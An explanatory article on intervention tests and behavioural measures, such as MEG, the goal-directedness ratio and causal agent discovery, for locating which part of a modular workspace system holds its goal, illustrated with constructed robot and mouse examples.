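# Intervention tests for finding which part of a modular system holds its goal

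## What it means for one part of a modular system to hold the goal

A modular system divides its work among separate parts. In one family of such systems, each part, or specialist, handles one kind of information or task and offers content or a plan to the rest. The specialists share a workspace, a channel that sends whatever enters it to all of them. Its capacity is limited, so a process called the arbiter decides which offers get in. Programmers have built systems like this since the 1970s, and an influential theory of consciousness describes the human brain as one.

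A modular system can behave as if it had a goal. A warehouse robot with a dozen modules may head for the loading dock from wherever it starts and find a way round whatever blocks the aisle. The goal might lie in the specialist that plans deliveries, in the arbiter, or in the scoring rule that the arbiter applies, which an engineer could rewrite without changing anything else. Or it might depend on the whole arrangement, so that no single part holds it. Anyone who wants to change what the robot pursues, or to reuse one of its modules in another machine without also transferring the goal, needs to know which of these is true.

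Intervention tests are experiments to find which part holds the goal. The tester removes, replaces or disturbs one part and observes which goal the system's behaviour still serves. Studies of trained networks, brains and teams of language models have used parts of this method, but no published study seems to have run the whole set of tests on one workspace system. Much of the closest evidence is about how well a system performs or which module computes an answer, not about goals.

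The claim that a part "holds" a goal in this sense is about what happens under intervention. It does not imply that the part has desires or contains a sentence stating the goal.

### One cycle of a workspace system

A cycle starts with the specialists working in parallel, each on its own input. Any specialist with something to contribute makes an offer, and in many designs it attaches a bid, a number expressing the offer's strength. The arbiter ranks the offers by its salience criteria, the weights, thresholds or scoring rules that determine what counts as important. The winning offer enters the workspace, which sends it to every specialist. The specialists then update their internal states, abandon plans that the new content has made pointless, and prepare offers for the next cycle.

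*Cognibit* (2026), a paper on a gamified social app with language-model "twins", describes a version that runs every 100 milliseconds. Each module computes its salience with its own formula. The Emotion module's is 0.2 + 0.8 × emotional intensity, so its salience is 0.2 even when nothing emotional is happening. The system normalises the values and picks the highest. If no module exceeds a threshold of 0.7, the system tries to form a coalition among the top three. It then sends the winning content to all the specialists, so the Memory module, for example, can take in the emotional context. Finally, the system shifts its weights in favour of modules that keep succeeding.

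In that design, the salience criteria are spread across more than one component. The Emotion module contains its own formula, while the arbiter contains the threshold and the pick-the-highest rule. An engineer who replaced "the criteria" would have to specify which of these had been replaced. The weights also change with use, so a module that wins today might lose next week without any intervention. A tester would need to freeze the weights or keep measuring the unmodified system for comparison.

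Some workspaces have no single winner and no separate arbiter. In the small language model that He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built for their experiments, four modules write packets of information in each round. The packets compete with an empty option called NULL, and the broadcast is a weighted mixture,

b = Σ πₑ pₑ,

where pₑ is the packet from module e and πₑ is the weight that the network has learned to give it in that situation. The weights across the four modules and NULL add up to one, so a large share for NULL means that little gets broadcast at all. Here the arbiter is a set of learned numbers spread through the network. One can still intervene on it (by fixing the weights, say), but nobody can lift it out like a circuit board.

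### Blackboards, workspaces and where their designers put the goal

One ancestor of the workspace is the blackboard, a shared database through which independent programs cooperate. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, identifies the first blackboard system as Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that evolved between 1971 and 1976. Its specialists, called "knowledge sources", wrote hypotheses about syllables, words and phrases on the blackboard, and a scheduler repeatedly ran the waiting action with the highest priority (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980, *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*). Global workspace theory applied a similar layout to the mind. On this theory, many unconscious processes compete for a small workspace, and content becomes conscious when the workspace makes it available to the rest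 of the brain. The theory's founder, the psychologist Bernard Baars, devoted a whole part of *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988) to goals and voluntary control.

A global workspace sends its content to every specialist, including those that never registered an interest in it. In Hearsay-II, a blackboard monitor detected relevant changes and triggered the knowledge sources that had registered an interest in them. Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, describes a blackboard as passive storage that agents must keep checking and a workspace as actively pushing its content out, which overstates the difference, at least for Hearsay-II.

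Hearsay-II's designers wrote its goal into the scheduler, which acted as the arbiter, but they left parts of the evaluation to specialist modules called knowledge sources. The scheduler prioritized each action by estimating its usefulness in "fulfilling the overall system goal of recognizing the utterance". That estimate depended heavily on credibility ratings for the current hypotheses, which came from a knowledge source called RPOL. Another knowledge source, STOP, decided when to end the search and which phrase to output.

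Global workspace theory locates goals differently. Baars and Franklin (2003) describe unconscious networks, called contexts, that shape what becomes conscious without being conscious content themselves. They treat motives and emotions as "goal contexts", and executive functions as hierarchies of goal contexts. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, give the same role to attentional control, which they interpret as a policy for admitting behaviourally relevant information to the workspace. Both accounts come closest to placing goals in the salience criteria described above.

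A goal can also arrive through the workspace. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) discusses the experiment in which people counting one team's basketball passes fail to notice a gorilla. The instruction to count goes out to all processors first, and information about that team's passes then gets priority in the competition. If that description is right, content in the workspace becomes a criterion for what enters next. A tester who changed only the arbiter's built-in rule might miss this goal.

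In Shang's own system, a workspace for language-model agents, a generator agent proposes candidate thoughts, a critic scores each from −5 to +5, and a "Meta Agent" chooses one. The system's "ultimate objectives" and ethical boundaries are in a separate block of text, the "Core Self", which the program reinserts at the start of every cycle. The diagram therefore places the goal in the Core Self, outside both the specialists and the arbiter, but a component's label is only a hypothesis about its role. The sample Core Self mostly describes a character (curious, plain-spoken, "honest rather than agreeable") and would leave a lot of behaviour undetermined, and the language model behind the Meta Agent may well add tendencies of its own.

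The step from hand-written modules to trained ones came with Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. Their networks contain specialists that each keep an internal state, and a workspace with a small number of memory slots. At each stage the current contents of the workspace produce a set of queries, the specialists' states produce keys, and the match between query and key determines how much each specialist writes:

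M ← softmax( Q Kᵀ / √d ) V.

M is the workspace, Q the queries, K the keys, V the candidate content and d a scaling constant. In the soft version, every specialist writes in proportion to its match. In the top-k version, only the k best matches write (five, in one of the experiments). All the specialists then read the slots and update themselves. Since the queries come from M, whatever is already in the workspace helps select what enters next. The rest of the selection rule is in learned matrices.

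Goyal and colleagues tested whether this design improves performance. On a task that requires tracking a hidden object through a video, a transformer with a soft-competition workspace reached 71.33% accuracy against 70.83% for the ordinary transformer, a gain about as large as the ±0.44 reported around the ordinary model's score. The effect was clearer on Atari video games. Across 36 pairs of games, the version with a workspace beat the version without one by median ratios of 1.13 and 1.11 on the two games of a pair. In a task with bouncing balls, a score for how well the network kept the balls apart was 0.915 with five workspace slots but only 0.351 with ten. These results concern competence, the ability to achieve a goal when the system is aimed at it. Training tuned all the specialists in a network to the same task, so the competition had no rival goals to choose between. *Probing the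 "Conscious" Mind* reports a 2026 design, the Global Key-Value Workspace, that builds an explicit workspace into pretrained language models.

### Three interventions and a two-part definition

The bluntest intervention is ablation, which means removing a part or setting its output to zero or another uninformative value. It shows whether the system depends on the part, and often little more. He and Wu illustrate the limit with two modules that together answer the question "Where is the football?" One module has information about who holds each object, and the other has information about where each person is. Cutting the channel between them makes the answer fail, but it would do so whether the message carried the holder's name, for the receiving module to look up, or the finished answer. The ambiguity is worse for goals. Removing a robot's wheels ends all deliveries, even though the wheels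 don't hold the goal of delivering.

Replacement avoids some of this trouble. The tester swaps a part for one that does the same job with a different aim or rule, such as a working route planner that favours a different destination. The job still gets done, so if the system now heads somewhere else, a missing function is unlikely to be the reason. Perturbation changes a part by degrees, by adding noise or shifting a weight, and can locate a tipping point. If a small shift in one weight flips the system's choice, the two offers were nearly equal, which a test at a single setting would have missed.

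All three require the tester to state candidate goals beforehand. A candidate goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour might be directed at, such as delivering parcels or keeping the battery full. A tester who picks the goals afterwards can always find some outcome that the changed behaviour serves.

A goal-bearing component then has to satisfy two conditions. Replacing it changes which goal the behaviour serves, and keeping it preserves that goal when other parts are replaced. In symbols, let G(p, r) be the goal served by a system that consists of the part p and the rest r. The part p bears the goal g if G(p, r) = g in the untouched system and

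- G(p′, r) ≠ g when p′ replaces p by a part with a different aim or rule, and
- G(p, r′) = g when r′ replaces other parts of the system and leaves p alone.

Both conditions are necessary because each rules out a case that the other allows. Suppose that a specialist's bid and the arbiter's weight for that bid jointly decide the outcome. Replacing either one changes the goal, so each passes the change condition but fails the persistence condition, because the goal doesn't survive a change to the other. The goal therefore depends on the pair. Now suppose that two redundant modules carry the same aim, and either is enough to keep the system pursuing it. Each module preserves the goal when the tester replaces the other, but replacing either one alone changes nothing. A tester who tried only single replacements and looked only for change would wrongly conclude that neither module holds the goal.

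The definition is demanding in practice and leaves some room for interpretation. "Other parts" could mean every conceivable substitute, which no experiment can cover, so a claim that a part holds the goal covers only the substitutes that testers have tried. The substitutes also have to work with the rest of the system. Goyal and colleagues point out that specialists sharing a channel need a common language, and that their specialists acquire one by training together. A module from elsewhere may send messages that the others cannot use. If the system then fails, the tester has learned about the interface and nothing about the goal. The answer also depends on how the tester divides the system into parts. The goal may have a clear location if the arbiter and its scoring rule count as one part, but not if they count as two.

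### Three things a change of behaviour can mean

When an intervention changes a system's behavior, we still need to interpret the change. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a car in which some specialists handle routine driving and others raise alerts, about a loud sound or a child on the street, that can override the routine. The interventions that follow are hypothetical and use this car to illustrate the possible interpretations.

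Suppose an engineer alters one part and the car begins to stop at every loud noise. The car already had the goal of avoiding danger, and the intervention has made the car pursue it over other goals more often. The altered part therefore affects which goal the car pursues, but the goal of avoiding danger may be held in a specialist that the engineer never touched.

If the car instead starts driving to the nearest car wash, an outcome that no specialist had proposed, a new goal has appeared. The most likely source is the part the engineer put in, but a new part can also combine with old ones to favour an outcome that none of them favoured separately. Putting the same part into a second car whose other parts are different would help to distinguish these two explanations.

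The remaining possibility is that the car still heads for its old destination but drifts across lanes and misses its turns, in which case it has lost only competence. Success rates alone are bad evidence about goals because they fall both when the car fails to reach its destination and when it is no longer heading there. The pattern of the failures is more useful, since lost competence tends to scatter behaviour, whereas a changed goal redirects it. A single arrival at the car wash could be an accident, but if the car gets there from several starting points, and takes a detour when the usual road is closed, that is evidence that it is now aiming there.

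These effects can occur together, and one can cause another. If damage to the lane-tracking specialist weakens the offers for routine driving, the alert specialists may start to win by default, and the car will stop often. The loss of competence has let an existing goal take over. Someone who saw only the stopping might wrongly conclude that the lane tracker held the goal of getting to the destination.

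### A constructed warehouse robot

In a constructed example, a robot has a delivery specialist, a charging specialist and an arbiter, and its battery charge is 50 out of 100. The delivery specialist offers a plan to go to the dock, which would deliver 3 parcels and leave the charge at 30. The charging specialist offers a plan to go to the charger, which would deliver no parcels and leave the charge at 90. The candidate goals are delivering parcels and keeping the battery charged.

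An engineer could wire up this robot in at least two ways. In the *bidding design*, each specialist scores its own offer. The delivery specialist bids the number of parcels divided by 5, and the charging specialist bids the battery's missing charge divided by 100. The arbiter multiplies each bid by a weight, here 1 for both, and picks the offer with the highest weighted bid. In the *valuation design*, the specialists send only forecasts of each plan's results, and the arbiter picks the plan whose forecast has the most parcels.

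| | Bidding design | Valuation design |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery specialist sends | dock plan, bid 3/5 = 0.6 | dock plan, forecast: 3 parcels, charge 30 |
| Charging specialist sends | charger plan, bid 50/100 = 0.5 | charger plan, forecast: 0 parcels, charge 90 |
| Arbiter's rule | highest weighted bid, both weights 1 | most parcels |
| Comparison | 0.6 against 0.5 | 3 against 0 |
| Choice | dock | dock |

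Both robots go to the dock, and someone watching could fairly describe either one as trying to deliver parcels. But the two designs produce the trip differently. In the bidding design, the arbiter compares two numbers and has no information about parcels, so the preference for deliveries must come from how the specialists compute their bids, from the equal weights, or from both together. In the valuation design, the specialists report both parcels and charge, and the arbiter counts only the parcels.

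Watching the robots in more situations helps to a limited extent. If the charge falls to 30 while the dock plan still offers 3 parcels, the charging specialist in the bidding design now bids 0.7 against 0.6, and that robot goes to the charger. The robot with the valuation design carries on to the dock. This shows an observer that the two robots favour different things when the battery runs low.

The observer still does not know where in either machine the preference lies, and further observations cannot reveal it. In a variant of the bidding design, the specialists could send only the number of parcels and the missing charge, leaving the arbiter to divide by 5 and by 100. This variant would make the same choice as the bidding design in every state of the warehouse, even though the scoring would have moved from the specialists to the arbiter. An observer can tell these two machines apart only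 by opening them up and exchanging a specialist, an arbiter or a weight.

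## Behavioural measures of which goal a system pursues

Swapping a part of a robot is informative only if the tester can tell which goal the robot pursued before the swap and which it pursues afterwards. The tester has to infer both goals from behaviour, because where the robot holds its goal is still in dispute.

### Candidate goals, discriminating trials and goal scores

The tester first writes down the candidate goals. For the constructed warehouse robot, these are delivering parcels and keeping the battery charged. It also helps to include a simple habit, such as turning left at the first junction, because it can produce the same behaviour as a goal while the floor plan stays the same. Each candidate must be specific enough to imply an action in every situation the tester sets up.

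In most situations, the candidate goals lead to the same action. If the charger stands next to the dock, a robot aimed at deliveries and a robot aimed at a full battery make the same trip. A discriminating trial is a situation in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. A candidate's goal score is the share of these trials in which the system takes the action that goal would lead to.

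Suppose the robot has the bidding design. The tester runs seven trials, with starting charges of 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85. Three parcels are waiting in every trial, so the delivery specialist always bids 0.6. The charging specialist bids the missing charge divided by 100, so it wins only at 25 and 35. The robot therefore scores 5/7, or 0.71, for delivering and 0.29 for charging. The robot with the valuation design, whose arbiter counts only parcels, goes to the dock every time and scores 1 for delivering.

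A tester who had used only the two lowest charges would have given the bidding robot a delivery score of 0. The score depends on the trials as well as the robot, so the tester has to fix the trials in advance and use the same ones before and after an intervention. Mirroring half of the floor plans controls for the left-turn habit.

The two scores add up to 1 here because the robot has only two options. A real robot could also stop in the aisle or drive somewhere else, and the tester should count those runs instead of discarding them, since they may indicate lost competence or a goal missing from the list. If behaviour is partly random, the scores also have sampling error. With 20 trials, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 after an intervention would be weak evidence of a real change.

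### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A goal score weights every trial equally and looks at one choice at a time. That suits a robot at a junction, but not a long series of moves in which some matter far more than others and many would go well by luck. For such cases, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. MEG is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to something to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and it measures how good that prediction is.

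A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome, and here it stands for the candidate goal. The entropy H of a policy measures how random its choices are, given the information available at each choice. For every average utility u that some policy can reach, MacDermott and colleagues pick out the most random policy that reaches it. The maximum entropy policy set collects these policies:

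Π_U = ⋃ᵤ argmax { H(π) : E_π[U] = u }.

Each policy in the set leans towards the goal just as far as u requires and is otherwise random, so the set covers clumsy pursuers of the goal as well as perfect ones. For a single choice, its members have the form

π(d) ∝ exp( β · E[U | d] ),

where d is an option and β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the choice is random, a large positive β nearly always picks the best option, and a negative β favours the worst.

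MEG (Definition 3.2 in the paper) is the margin by which the best-fitting member of the set beats random guessing as a predictor of the system's actual policy:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* ∈ Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π*(D | Pa_D) − ln (1/|D|) ) ].

Each D is one of the system's decisions, Pa_D is the information that decision depends on, and |D| is its number of options. Scores are in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Random behaviour scores 0, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum, which is the sum of ln |D| over all decisions. In the paper's example, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does so scores ln 2, or 0.69.

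Now take a constructed robot that goes to the dock in 90% of trials and to the charger in the other 10%. The best-fitting member of the set for the goal of delivering makes the same 90:10 split, while random guessing makes a 50:50 split, so

MEG = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats.

An engineer then replaces a part, and the robot goes to the dock in only 10% of trials. The set also contains a policy with that split, which has a negative β, and the sum has the same two terms in the other order: 0.1 ln 0.2 + 0.9 ln 1.8 ≈ 0.37. The score is unchanged even though the goal has reversed. This is because MEG, as MacDermott and colleagues prove, stays the same when U is multiplied by any nonzero number, including −1. They regard MEG as measuring how unlikely it is that a performance, good or bad, came about by accident.

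For an intervention test that would be a serious blind spot, but a footnote in the same paper supplies the repair. It multiplies MEG by the sign of the difference between the policy's average utility and that of random behaviour:

signed MEG_U(π) = sign( E_π[U] − E_random[U] ) × MEG_U(π).

The robot then goes from +0.37 to −0.37.

With more than two options, a negative score for one goal no longer implies a matching positive score for another. Suppose the robot can also stand still, and that after the intervention it never goes to the dock and splits its trials evenly between charging and standing still. With a utility of 1 for the option that fulfils a goal and 0 for the others, its signed MEG is −0.41 for delivering and only 0.06 for charging. One can conclude little more than that the robot avoids the dock, so the tester needs a score for every candidate goal.

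To compute MEG, the tester needs the system's policy or a set of recorded runs, a utility function for the candidate goal (or a family of them to search), and a way to run other policies in the same environment. The tester doesn't need an explicit causal model of the environment, but recordings alone aren't enough, because the calculation compares the system with policies that nobody has observed. Running those policies is easy with a simulated robot and much harder in a working warehouse.

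A search over a family of goals can produce a better description of a system's behaviour than the official goal. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues widened the rewarded region from one square to four and scored a policy that was optimal for each version. MEG for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the region grew, because more policies would have done well. The score for the best-fitting utility function from the search stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policies headed for the nearest rewarded squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted their behaviour better than the official one.

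A MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes the tester chooses. With a rich enough family of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions, so a high score for a language model with respect to the text it outputs would be uninformative. If the tester leaves out the variable that the system is aimed at, the score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that MEG covers only the situations a system actually encounters. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in the first move and then spend the rest of the run in different places, and replacing a part could cause such a difference. The calculation may also be intractable for large systems. The paper's experiments are preliminary and use one small grid world.

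MEG also can't distinguish an end from a means when the system can influence the end only through that means. For example, a theorem about MEG implies that if a robot can affect deliveries only by being at the dock, it appears at least as strongly directed at being at the dock as at delivering. Telling the two apart takes a causal test for what the system pursues for its own sake.

### Separating aim from ability

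A robot that is aimed at the dock but keeps losing its way can have the same MEG as one that is hardly aimed at the dock. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object on these grounds to approaches that equate goal-directedness with performance, and they count MEG among them. (Tom Everitt is an author of both papers.) Their alternative compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

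GD = ( E[R_π] − E[R₀] ) / ( E[R_c] − E[R₀] ).

GD is (R_π − R₀)/(R_c − R₀), where R_π is the system's result, R₀ is the result of random actions, and R_c is the best result that the system's abilities allow. A system that fully uses its abilities scores 1, even if it is clumsy, and one that does worse than random scores below 0. In a hypothetical example, if random stacking produces a 15 cm tower, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, then GD is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

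R_c is the hardest quantity to estimate, and Everitt and colleagues do it using subtasks. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked the model to estimate one block's height on its own and recorded its mistakes. They used these in 10,000 simulated runs to estimate how tall the towers would be if the model measured just as carefully during the full task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building the tower, and most built worse towers than their skill allowed. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped a little. The tests date from March and April 2025, so the rankings are of historical interest, but the gap between what a system can do and what it does when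 pursuing a goal is a problem for anyone who judges a system's goals by its results.

The method assumes that a model makes a fuller effort on a small subtask than on a long one. If it makes less than full effort on both, the estimate of its ability is too low and its GD too high. GD also measures only how fully the model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given models other objectives, such as keeping answers short, which would compete with careful measuring. A low GD could therefore result from the model pursuing a second goal.

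A tester of modular systems can use the principle without the formula. Alongside the discriminating trials, the tester runs trials that direct the system at one goal at a time. For delivery, the tester can instruct the system to deliver, reward it for delivering, or take the charger away. The tester then does the same for charging. Rewards may retrain the system, so the reward trials are run on a copy. The invented figures below are for three separate experiments in which an engineer replaced the parts P, Q and R.

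| | Goes to dock | Goes to charger | Goes to neither | Reaches dock when directed there | Reaches charger when directed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched robot | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P replaced | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Q replaced | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| R replaced | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Replacing P redirects the robot without changing its abilities. With Q replaced, the robot delivers half as often as before, but it also reaches the dock only about half as often when that is its only task, so lost competence explains the drop. Replacing R gives the same goal scores as replacing Q, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, but with R replaced the robot can still reach both places. Either it now pursues a goal that isn't on the list, or the two offers block each other when both are present.

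### A language model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a text version of a grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square. It had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The researchers compared each step with the shortest paths found by a search algorithm. The share of steps that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

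To check for habits tied to the layout, the researchers mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no statistically significant difference in success or accuracy, and the largest effect size was 0.109. A system following a rule such as "go right whenever possible" would be unlikely to have performed equally well under all four changes.

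The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps led towards the key. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

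A tester with "collect keys" on the list of candidates might read the two-path layout as a score of 0.67 for that goal. Attraction to an object can pass for a goal because the tester counts how often the system reaches an outcome, and attraction raises that count too. In this layout both paths serve the official goal equally well, so a very slight attraction is enough to determine which one the model takes. A goal should persist when pursuing it has some disadvantage. This attraction mostly didn't, since the model left the key alone in 83% of runs in the layout without a door. The 67.3% also lacks a baseline, because Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same path when no key lay on it.

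The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress the association. A simpler explanation is the prompt, which described keys as able to unlock doors and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open one, even in grids that had no door. A tester could separate these explanations by rewriting the prompt, replacing the letter K with a symbol that has no associations, and lengthening the detour to see how far the model will go for the key. Removing the door already resembles outcome devaluation, in which psychologists make a reward worthless and watch whether an animal still works for it. In a modular system, an intervention might bring out an existing attraction like this without creating a new goal. For example, if an engineer weakens the module that plans the route to the exit, an attraction to the key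 that was too weak to change the system's route may start to change it.

A model can also step in the wrong direction because its internal picture of the grid is wrong. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct this picture from the model's internal activity, and found that on average 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This is suggestive at best, because the reconstructions were blurry and the model's steps fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one overall. The researchers also copied in internal activity from a run in which the agent or the goal square was elsewhere. Copying a single layer did not change the next step in any of 456 attempts, whereas copying all the layers always did. This result concerns where the network keeps information about the grid, and would not by itself show where it holds a goal.

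### What behaviour leaves open

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that unknown beliefs limit behavioural tests even under generous assumptions. The paper's idealised system always takes the best action according to its internal model of the world, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it has been observed. Observers may still be unable to tell what it will do in other environments.

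Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. They describe two internal models that agree on every probability an observer could record. Then they imagine patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under one model, the first treatment now works for 80% of these patients and the second for 20%. Under the other, the first works for 40% and the second for 80%. The AI's choice would therefore depend on which model it has, and its past behaviour does not reveal this. The goal, healthy patients, is known and the same in both cases.

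Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which observers can rule an option out. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range of choices it might make, provided that its beliefs are correct in those environments too. If the observers know only that the new environment will differ, and not how, they can't rule out any option. The same is true if the system pursues a hidden goal and they know nothing about how it relates to the success they can observe. In the medical example, even assuming that the hidden goal agrees with at least 90% of observed successes wasn't enough to exclude either treatment.

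Intervention tests also have this problem, because a changed belief can look like a changed goal. Suppose an engineer replaces the charging specialist in the constructed robot with the valuation design, and the new specialist wrongly forecasts 4 parcels for a trip to the charger. The forecast for the dock plan is still 3, so the robot now goes to the charger in every trial and its delivery score drops from 1 to 0. If the engineer removes the charger, the robot drives to the dock without difficulty, which seems to rule out lost competence. Yet the arbiter still picks the plan with the highest parcel forecast, as it did before the replacement. To find this out, the tester has to compare the forecasts with the number of parcels the trips deliver.

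### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is technical. In a grid without cheese, no route is better than another, so MEG gives a score of zero both to a mouse searching for cheese and to a mouse wandering at random. One can sensibly read that zero as an absence of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard note that it is also the highest possible score in that grid, and that similar problems arise with other ways of modelling the outcomes. In practice, the tester can avoid the difficulty by leaving out goals that the system cannot affect.

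Granularity is harder to deal with, because adding a condition to the description of a goal always produces another candidate. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the causal models behind MEG assume a single agent whose surroundings don't respond to it strategically. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each has to take the other's choices into account, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score expresses how well a modelling framework fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

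They also don't expect much from examining a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given their raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. The experiment tested only one way of reading one kind of network, so it supports the general claim less than the conceptual arguments do.

One could reply that an intervention test doesn't need objectivity in this sense. It compares one system before and after a change, so it only needs the same measure both times, just as a thermometer with an arbitrary zero can still show warming. If the engineer doubles the arbiter's weight for charging bids in the constructed bidding robot, the charge below which the robot prefers the charger rises from 40 to 70, and the delivery score over the seven trials described earlier falls from 0.71 to 0.29. Anyone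 who repeats the trials will get the same fall, whatever they believe about goals.

Even a fixed measure can mislead if the trials cover the wrong situations. With trials only at charges of 45, 55 and 65, the delivery score would have dropped from 1 to 0, and the tester might have concluded that the goal had changed completely. With trials only at 75 and 85, the score would have stayed at 1, and the tester might have concluded that the weight plays no part. The granularity problem also remains. If a new delivery specialist aims to deliver only parcels under 5 kg, and every parcel in the trials is lighter than that, the scores won't change. A result of "no change" therefore applies only to the listed candidates in the tested situations.

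The intervention can also affect the measurement by changing which situations the system gets into, since MEG depends on them. If people work in the same aisles, they may start to behave differently around a robot that brakes more often, which brings back the problem of several agents. The tester can prevent most of this by starting each trial from a set position and scripting what everyone else does.

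The reply therefore supports the comparative claim that an intervention changed which of the listed goals the system serves in the tested situations. It doesn't settle whether the robot's goal was ever "deliver parcels" rather than "be at the dock". Rajcic and Søgaard would probably be content with this, since they accept such measures as practical tools if users state their assumptions openly and keep to suitable settings. A sensible precaution is to prepare a second measure before the intervention, with different trials and differently worded candidate goals. If only one measure shows a change, the tester has a reason to examine the trials before drawing conclusions about the part.

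## The causal test for what a system pursues for its own sake

If a robot can deliver parcels only at the dock, watching it go there won't show whether it is aimed at delivering parcels or just at being at the dock. An engineer might find out by changing the warehouse so that going to the dock no longer gets parcels delivered. A robot aimed at deliveries would then have no reason to keep going there. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) builds a formal procedure from experiments of this kind. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

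A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets the most profitable price, by contrast, would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

### Causal models and mechanism variables

A causal model lists variables and gives each one an equation that determines its value from the variables that directly affect it, plus random noise. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant or a different rule.

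Kenton and colleagues use two layers of variables. Object-level variables describe what happens in a single run, such as which way a mouse goes and where it ends up. Each has one mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of a choice is the decision rule, or policy, and the mechanism of an outcome is a fact about the world, such as how slippery the floor is.

Researchers often assume that mechanisms don't affect each other. The law relating altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. An agent's policy breaks this assumption because it depends on how the world works. An arrow from the mechanism of an outcome to the mechanism of a choice means that the policy changes when the way the outcome is produced changes.

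### The mouse on the ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Its chances are

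P(cheese | goes right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

P(cheese | goes left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30.

The mouse should therefore go right. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two chances swap and the mouse should go left. Changing p to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips, has the same effect. Going right is best when p and q are both above 0.5 or both below it.

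The mouse can respond only if it can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the experimenter puts the mouse in the same grid many times. A mechanism intervention changes p or q in every run, so the mouse can learn from earlier runs. An object-level intervention changes something in one run after the mouse has finished learning, so it has no chance to adapt.

To find the arrows, the experimenter takes two variables at a time, holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. For the mouse, both the slipperiness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese turn out to have arrows to the policy.

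### Separating ends from means

The mouse's policy responds to the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets cheese. The experimenter can confirm this by removing that effect, for instance by tossing a coin after each run to decide whether the mouse gets any. Once the mouse has learned about the coin, it has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, because its position was only a means of getting cheese.

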